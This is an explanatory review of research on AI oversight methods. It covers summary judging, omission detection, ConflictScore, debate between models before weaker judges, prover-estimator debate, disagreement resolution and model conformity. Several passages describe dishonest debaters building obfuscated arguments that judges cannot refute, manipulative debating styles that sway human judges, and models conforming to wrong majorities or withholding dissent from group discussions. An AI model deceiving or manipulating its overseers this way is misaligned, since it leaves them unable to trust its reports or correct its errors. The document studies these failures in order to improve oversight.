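Another approach is to ask people whether a summary represents their view. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), participants wrote an opinion on a public issue and then rated a summary of other people's opinions on it. When general-purpose models rated the same summaries, the correlation between their ratings and the participants' never exceeded 0.4. A person therefore needs to check a model's estimate of how well a summary covers dissent.

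### Finding omissions

Asking a judge "Is anything missing?" works poorly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes with one planted error each. The judges scored the faulty note below an intact copy 79–94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50–63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. This may be because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine, but models also did poorly in *AbsenceBench* (2025), where they were given both the original and the shortened text.

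Replacing the open question with a list of specific ones helped. In one version, a single prompt told the judge to list the facts in the consultation transcript and then check whether each was in the note. This judge flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of intact ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best ordinary scoring judge. It still missed most of the faulty notes, and it also failed when the omitted fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

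For a disagreement report, the table from step 4 already provides the list. For each position in the table, the checker can answer a question such as "Does the report state that model 5 warns of slower clearance?" This should be easier than checking a whole medical consultation because the table has only a few rows, but Fox and colleagues did not test it.

Telling the writer to include everything does not reliably make a report more complete. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested this with five models that used data to explain events in motor races. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when the prompt asked for every supportable fact, and only two of the five improved.

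### ConflictScore

A sentence can have support in the sources even though other sources contradict it. "The combination is safe" follows from four of the five answers, so a checker that looks for any supporting source would approve it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this problem in three steps:

1. A model splits the text into separate claims.
2. It labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A source counts as supporting even if it supports only part of the claim.
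3. Two scores summarise the labels. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and one contradicting source. ConflictScore-Ratio divides the number of contradicting sources by the number of supporting and contradicting sources for each claim, then averages the results.

Lower scores are better on both measures. The first score shows how widespread conflicts are, and the second shows how one-sided the opposition to each claim is. Again treating model 3's answer as a plain "safe", the drug example gives these scores:

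| Text | Sources for and against | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The combination is safe." | 4 for, 1 against | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "Four models call the combination safe and one calls it unsafe", kept as one claim | 5 for, 0 against | 0 | 0 |
| The same sentence, split into "safe" and "unsafe" | 4 for, 1 against; 1 for, 4 against | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The measure works well when the first step leaves the accurate sentence whole. If that step splits the sentence, it gets a worse ratio than the one that hides the dissent.

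The labelling is fairly reliable. Liu and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3.5 Flash could tell which of 2,293 claims had conflicting sources. It had 98% precision and 90% recall. They inspected 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the answer key, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

They then asked three models to write short reports on 100 contentious topics, using sources that disagreed. One prompt didn't mention conflict, another included a brief request for caution and balance, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting conflicts. The table gives the share of claims in conflict.

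| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance barely changed the scores, and the detailed rules made Qwen's worse. But these scores aren't enough to conclude that such prompts don't work. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules may have produced more sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y", which the method splits and counts as conflicts even when the whole report is balanced. Human ratings of the same reports would help show whether the prompts work.

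Using the conflict labels as feedback gave clearer results. Four models answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions with the help of web sources, then answered again after seeing which of their claims had conflicting sources. Their accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a prompt that only told them to weigh the evidence carefully. With the feedback, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers that were flagged and changed 5 of the 171 right ones to wrong answers.

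One of the spoiled answers was about chewing gum in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but changed its answer because several sources claimed that chewing it is illegal too. ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so model 5's cited warning would count the same as each of the four unsupported "safe" answers.

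## Running a debate before a weaker judge

A disagreement report leaves its reader to decide which model is right. A debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't settle the question alone, because each model can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

### The procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the original version:

1. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer.
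2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One model's win is the other's loss.

In the drug example, model 1 might open with "safe" and model 5 with "unsafe, because of slower clearance". Model 1 replies that no drug reference lists such an effect, and model 5 quotes a line from one that does. The judge only has to look up that line, which takes no training in pharmacology. The line is the crux, the specific point the disagreement depends on.

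Anyone who sets up a debate has several choices to make:

- **Sides.** Irving and colleagues let both models choose their answers, and the two may even agree. Most later experiments assign opposite answers, so one model has to argue for something false. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* drops opposing sides and has the models look for the answer together.
- **Turns.** If the models speak simultaneously, neither sees the other's latest statement. If they alternate, the second speaker can reply at once and gets the last word.
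- **Rounds.** Three is common. More rounds give a model more chances to rebut, but also give the judge more to read.
- **Evidence.** The judge may see everything the debaters see, or only what they choose to quote.

The choice of evidence seems to matter most. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found no significant difference between debates with simultaneous and alternating turns, or between debates with one round and three.

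### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The central claim behind debate, in the words of Irving and colleagues, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer to a complicated question usually needs other false statements to support it, and the opponent only has to refute one of them.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments, so the judge never compares every advantage of the two places. If both debaters always pick their best reply, the end of that line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't evaluate an expert's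 opening move, but can count the score after two experts have finished the game.

For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰), and the judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't check a million of them. Alice must also split her total into a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that count in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks it.

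Alice wins a debate with one statement each if she has a statement x about the question q such that the judge H sides with her whatever reply y Bob gives, or in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Longer debates add more alternating steps. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters and enough steps, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many games. A judge who only checks one model's proposed solution is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found.

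Whether debaters must commit to their answers affects how often the honest one wins. Irving and colleagues tested a game in which two programs showed a judge six pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of games when its opponent had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the opponent could switch digits. The game involved no language, and neither program could misreport a pixel.

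The central claim is an assumption about judges, and Irving and colleagues list reasons it may fail. If a judge already believes Alice's false statement, Bob's reply may not change the judge's mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the related idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

True statements don't seem to have much of an advantage when no opponent argues back. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that was always right. Truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident. The experiment had no opposing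 debater, so it doesn't refute the claim about debate, but it suggests that any advantage for truth in a debate has to come mostly from the opponent's arguments.

### Obfuscated arguments

The counting game works because Bob knows which half of the range is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates between people in which the honest debater often didn't know where the error was. In debates about physics problems, the dishonest debater could give an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step.

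Prime numbers again give an example. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose both debaters learn from this test that the product of two enormous primes is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method does that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right.

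The judge can't accept "there must be an error somewhere", because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who doesn't. Barnes and Christiano had already found remedies for simpler tricks. To stop debaters from changing the meaning of earlier statements, for example, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. They found no remedy for obfuscation, and concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

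Prover-estimator debate offers a partial answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need for the opponent to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
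4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a person can check what is left.

Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can still rate the overall conclusion as false, because its estimates imply an average of one false subclaim in the ten, so the prover no longer benefits from making an obfuscated argument.

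But an estimator can also attack a sound argument by rating many of its steps slightly too low. The guarantee that an honest prover wins therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims make only small changes to the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so that argument is fairly stable. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right is unstable, because if each step has a 0.1% chance of error and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is always wrong.

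When the prover can find only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even if they are correct. This is the safer mistake, but it could rule out many long technical arguments, which are among those people most need help with. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so the prover can use only a few at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The proof is about idealised debaters and does not show that language models would behave this way.

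### Hidden and visible evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the most encouraging early experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge had to answer two-option questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters spoke simultaneously for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotes matched the story.

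| Help for the judge | Model judges, accuracy | Human judges, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is what the central claim would predict.

In earlier work on these reading questions, one-turn and two-turn debates did not significantly help human judges, but the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the likely reasons: the 2023 debates ran until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story, whereas judges in the earlier work had a short time to look at it.

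When the judge can't read the story, a good quote can supply the missing evidence. In other cases, the judge may have all the evidence but be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine sets of questions. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every model judge except the weakest, although giving the judge the article worked better still. When the judge could see everything, as in mathematics and logic problems, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, and it made the judge less accurate when the judge and the debaters were the same model.

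Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but the baseline was weak. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultant in such comparisons is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A judge that believes every consultant would therefore score exactly 50%. When the consultant model could choose its answer, it was right 84% of the time on the text questions with visible evidence, so the same judge would have scored 84%.

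Kenton and colleagues also analysed the cases where a model argued for the answer it preferred. In consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. Debate made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers, but somewhat more likely to reject right ones.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with visible evidence, using newer models that choose their own sides. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions in two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy because the model doesn't have to defend an answer it would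 reject.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with solutions that a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41, because it finds none of the incorrect ones.

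The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
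| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which made the judge's verdicts worse in consultancy but hardly affected them in debate. The two logic pairs were not rerun with the simpler prompt, so their gains may be overstated too.

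In the three pairs that gained, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For example, a critic could point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it. The Opus judge was unusual because it had been too strict when it saw only the solution. Its largest change was that it accepted more correct solutions.

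Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why some pairs gained and others didn't. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the criticism rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held in the three pairs that gained. Both failed in the other two, where the critic's macro-F1 was within a point or so of the judge's.

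The conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show that both are necessary. The gpt-oss judge checked far less once a critic appeared, yet its accuracy barely changed, as would be expected if it simply followed a critic no better than itself. In the pairs that gained, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. Checking should matter more when the critic has a reason to mislead, which these critics did not. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, since the three pairs that gained were the most capable.

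The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening position. The macro-F1 scores for the larger Qwen debaters show both this and the effect of a stronger judge.

| What the judge saw | Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | Judge: Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
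| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points with the weaker judge to 3.3 with the stronger one, because the stronger judge could find more of the errors itself. A single criticism brought the weaker judge up to the stronger judge's level. Someone who trusts the stronger model could use it as the judge, so pairing the cheaper, weaker judge with a critic makes most sense when people trust the weaker model more, or when the judge stands in for a person.

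The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

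People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The study spread 507 people over five conditions, and the debate group's percentages are consistent with a group of 92. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be a return to a more typical score. Its final accuracy was only modestly better than guessing.

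The results for models were mixed. This table gives the accuracy of judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy and could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and also helped GPT-4o, but made no significant difference to the other three commercial models. The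 judges in this test had been told what to believe, so they may not respond to evidence as a mistaken judge would.

Panels of model judges did not help much either. Majority votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, not a significant change. Seven copies did no better. Making the judges discuss the question until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges with a correct minority view gave it up more often than judges with an incorrect minority view.

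The exception was a panel of seven judges drawn from different models, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But these judges had been right 61.3% of the time before they saw the debate, so the debate and discussion together added only 3 points. Human panels improved more. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

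### Manipulative styles

Even when debate helps a judge, the judge may respond to style as well as substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a manipulative style: repeated emphasis on early information, unnecessary jargon, excessive length or fallacious reasoning. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

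Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a manipulative style, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that gap is the average shift towards the manipulative side. Liu and colleagues estimate it at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift was similar for each style, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but was not statistically significant for any single style. Each style had far fewer participants than the whole study, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that any particular style is harmless.

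The 8.6-point shift is probably larger than such styles would produce in general, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulative side and none away from it. The styles helped whichever side used them, including the side accusing the real culprit. If both sides used the same style, the effects might partly cancel out, but the study didn't test that.

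Only 30% of participants correctly named the side that used manipulation, and they chose that side less often than other participants did (48% against 63%). Recognising manipulation may protect people from it, but participants named the manipulative side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited things like motive. Asking judges to look for physical evidence might help, but this comparison doesn't prove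 it.

### Why the results conflict

Whether debate helped depended partly on what the judge lacked. Khan's judges hadn't read the story, and a marked quote could supply the missing fact. Carro's human participants lacked knowledge of obscure topics, while most of the model judges already had it. Elasky's five judges could see all the evidence, and three still gained from debate. Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge something new that the judge can check. But new facts are not always enough. Participants in the detective debates hadn't read the stories either, yet they were right only about half the time overall. Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen innocent suspects whom many readers suspected, so accurate facts could support either side.

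Assigning sides explains why debate can beat consultancy without beating a judge who works alone, as Kenton and colleagues found. It may also make debate look better than it is, because models trained to be honest may argue badly for a false answer. But it can't explain all the differences in results. Carro and colleagues also assigned sides, and debate did no better than consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

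The judge's ability also matters. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. That fits Gemma's collapse and the poor results when the same model is both judge and debater. It fits less well with the gains among human judges, who were probably furthest behind the debaters on these topics. But people and models differ in more than ability, and nobody has varied the task, the sides and the judge separately on the same questions, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

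The detective study compared debates with and without manipulation but had no group that judged without a debate, so it doesn't contradict the gains found elsewhere. A debate could make people more accurate on average and still reward the side with the more manipulative style.

### Checks before relying on a debate

These checks need questions with known answers, similar to those the debate will have to settle.

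1. Let the judge answer alone, with all the evidence it will have in real use. If debate doesn't beat this, it isn't worth the cost. Beating a consultant who has to lie half the time is not enough.

2. Have the critic and the judge separately label the same answers as right or wrong. If the critic is no better than the judge, its criticism is unlikely to help. This takes a large test: even with nearly a thousand problems, Elasky and colleagues could rule out only gains above about 3 to 5 points in the two pairs that did not improve.

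3. Include some criticisms that are known to be wrong. A judge that accepts them as readily as sound ones is following the critic instead of checking its claims. Reading a sample of the judge's explanations helps too, although a judge can describe a check that it did badly.

4. Try a single criticism before paying for several rounds. If the verdicts are the same, the extra rounds are only giving the judge more to read.

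5. Swap the speaking order, as in any test of a judge, and limit the length of each statement. Neither step protects against jargon or bad reasoning.

6. Look at how the debates end. A verdict deserves more trust if it rests on something the judge could check, such as a line in a drug reference or a failing test. If one side can only insist that a long argument must contain an error somewhere, the question is unresolved, whichever side the judge prefers.

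Passing these checks shows that the debate works with the models as they are now. In every experiment with language models described here except the self-play study, the debaters were not trained to win debates, and such training could change the results.

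## Having the models resolve their disagreement first

In a debate with assigned sides, a model must keep defending its answer even after its opponent exposes a mistake in it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues propose Disagreement Resolution, which lets both models change their answers before the judge decides. The idea comes from mediation, where a mediator helps two sides reach agreement instead of ruling between them.

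### The procedure

1. Two models answer the same question separately and give their reasons. The procedure continues only if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasons, lists every point of conflict and states which side has the stronger case on each. This is meant to isolate the crux.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
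4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the models agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the final positions and picks an answer.

In the drug example, models 1 and 5 should find that their disagreement depends on whether the first drug slows clearance of the second. Model 1 might then change its answer if model 5 can quote the drug reference, and model 5 might withdraw its warning if it can't.

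In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two models had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and name the correct intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 started with that answer, and GPT-4o started with 6. They swapped answers on the first turn and swapped back on the second. On the third, Claude kept 3/7 and GPT-4o adopted it.

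The models ended up right, but partly by luck. If Claude had switched on the first turn and GPT-4o had not, they would have agreed on 6. GPT-4o's solution used only three of the four numbers, but Claude didn't point this out until the turn in which GPT-4o conceded.

### Three endings

If one model starts out right and the other wrong, the procedure can end in three ways:

- **Truth consensus:** both models end with the right answer.
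- **Agreement trap:** both end with the wrong answer.
- **Disagreement collapse:** they are still divided when the turns run out.

Suppose the judge always accepts an agreed answer. Its accuracy is then roughly the chance that both models end up right, plus the chance that they stay divided times the judge's accuracy on divided cases:

accuracy ≈ P(both right) + P(divided) × q

Suppose both models end up right in 50% of cases, both end up wrong in 20%, and they stay divided in the other 30%. If a judge is right in 55% of the divided cases, overall accuracy is 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 66.5%. In a debate with fixed sides, every case stays divided, so the same judge would be right 55% of the time.

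| Judge's accuracy on divided cases | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 72.5% |

Disagreement Resolution helps the weaker judge but harms the stronger one. The break-even accuracy for a judge equals the share of agreements that are right, here 50 out of 70 (71.4%), and a judge more accurate than that does better by judging the dispute directly. This comparison assumes that divided cases are equally hard under both methods, but cases that remain divided after a discussion may be harder.

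Jiang and colleagues prove that a judge can be guaranteed to benefit from such advice only if at least one of the models is more capable than the judge. They also prove that if the models nearly always agree, accuracy depends mainly on them and hardly at all on the judge. Finally, they prove that a weak enough judge does better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate, provided both models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

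The calibration score in the third result, β, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The proof shows that both models end up right with a probability of at least 1 − 8β, so a score of 0.01 would guarantee a probability of at least 92%.

The models in the experiments were far from that. Their scores were about 0.07–0.14 on turns when they chose the right answer and 0.41–0.55 when they chose the wrong one. Averaged over all turns, each model scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about the same as the 0.25 a model would score by always claiming 50% confidence. These scores are partly due to a crude scale that counted "high" confidence as only 75%. But the theorem guarantees nothing at these levels, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

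### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from three very hard benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They kept 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy.

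| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution clearly beat debate, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. For the first pair of models, letting the judge read two separate arguments worked better than either method. Overall, accepting the stronger model's first answer would have worked best, but users often don't know which model is stronger.

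Part of the gain might have come from one model in each pair being right more often than the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a subset where each model started out right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 settings.

The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. Overall accuracy was 62.1%, so more than a third of cases must have ended in the agreement trap. On HLE, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on a wrong answer about 60% of the time, even though Claude had started with the right answer in 63.6% of those cases.

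The results fit the formula when broken down by judge strength. For the first pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone on each benchmark. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. These differences are small and come from a single pair of older models.

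The results also depend on which cases are selected. In real use, both models may start out wrong, and then any agreement they reach will usually be wrong too. The method cannot correct an error the models share from the start, because it needs a disagreement to work on.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they consider debate as vulnerable to a dishonest model as their own method, Disagreement Resolution. Their method may be more vulnerable. The honest model's objection always reaches the judge in a debate, but in Disagreement Resolution the honest model may withdraw it, and the judge then sees two models in agreement.

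### How readily models give way

Honest models can also concede for bad reasons, such as conformity, which means adopting an answer because others hold it. Disagreement Resolution limits conformity by using only two models, so neither faces a majority. A discussion among all five models in the drug example wouldn't have this protection.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the number of supporters matters by controlling what a model's four peers answered. The model ended up right 14.0% of the time with one right peer and three wrong ones, 61.2% with two right peers, and 89.2% with three. Model 1 in the drug example would be in the first situation, since three of its peers answer "safe" or "safe with monitoring" and one gives a warning.

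Discussion also makes models' errors more correlated. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared three copies of a small model that read each other's answers with three that only reconsidered their own. Reading each other's answers increased the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. After twelve rounds, the three copies were equivalent to only 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 without communication. Groups that started split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

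When models switch to their peers' answers, they may partly be treating those answers as evidence, which is reasonable. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) removed that explanation by using questions with no right answer, such as whether a banana or an apple would look better in a room. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations or that the group would keep working together. Models can therefore respond to social pressure even when the other votes carry no more information.

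Models seem to make small changes of position most readily. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested conformed, mainly towards answers close to their own. In the drug example, model 3 might therefore drop "with monitoring" more readily than model 5 would drop its warning. The paper also reports that ten peers often had no more effect than five.

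A second dissenter may not help much either. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from a rival group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

### Withheld dissent

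A model that gives the majority's answer in a group discussion may still give a different one when asked separately. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* by asking each model for its answer twice per round, once for the group and once in an isolated query that no other model would see. They do not claim that the second answer is what the model believes.

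They describe a discussion with three rates:

- c is how often a model that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often its private answer then changes too.
- γ is the net rate at which models that see dissent move towards the right answer.

A correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, that is, if c is below γ / (γ + a). If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, the minority can win only if models withhold dissent less than 40% of the time. This threshold applies when each model sees at least three others. With only one other model, as in Disagreement Resolution, there is no majority to go along with, so there is no such threshold.

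In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold, and this pattern was clear on three of four benchmarks. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, it roughly halved conformity to a wrong majority, to 6.7%. But Mansuri and colleagues found that it made models' private answers more likely to follow the majority, and that reasoning models mostly shared evidence for their own answers. The tasks may explain the difference. Reasoning helps a model that can answer the question alone, whereas Mansuri and colleagues split the necessary clues among the models, so each depended on what the others shared.

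### What *Silent Dissent* found inside the models

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of the original answer inside models that had given in. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located?", where a model has to work out "Spain" to answer "Madrid". After the model's first answer, three scripted peers all answered "Rome". As the model began its second answer, they used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words its internal activity was leaning towards.

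The researchers scored how often the original premise ("Spain") was among the top 100 candidates, minus how often an unrelated premise was. The table gives this score only for cases where the model gave in. In a second version, they hid the model's earlier answer from it.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Premise score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
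| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
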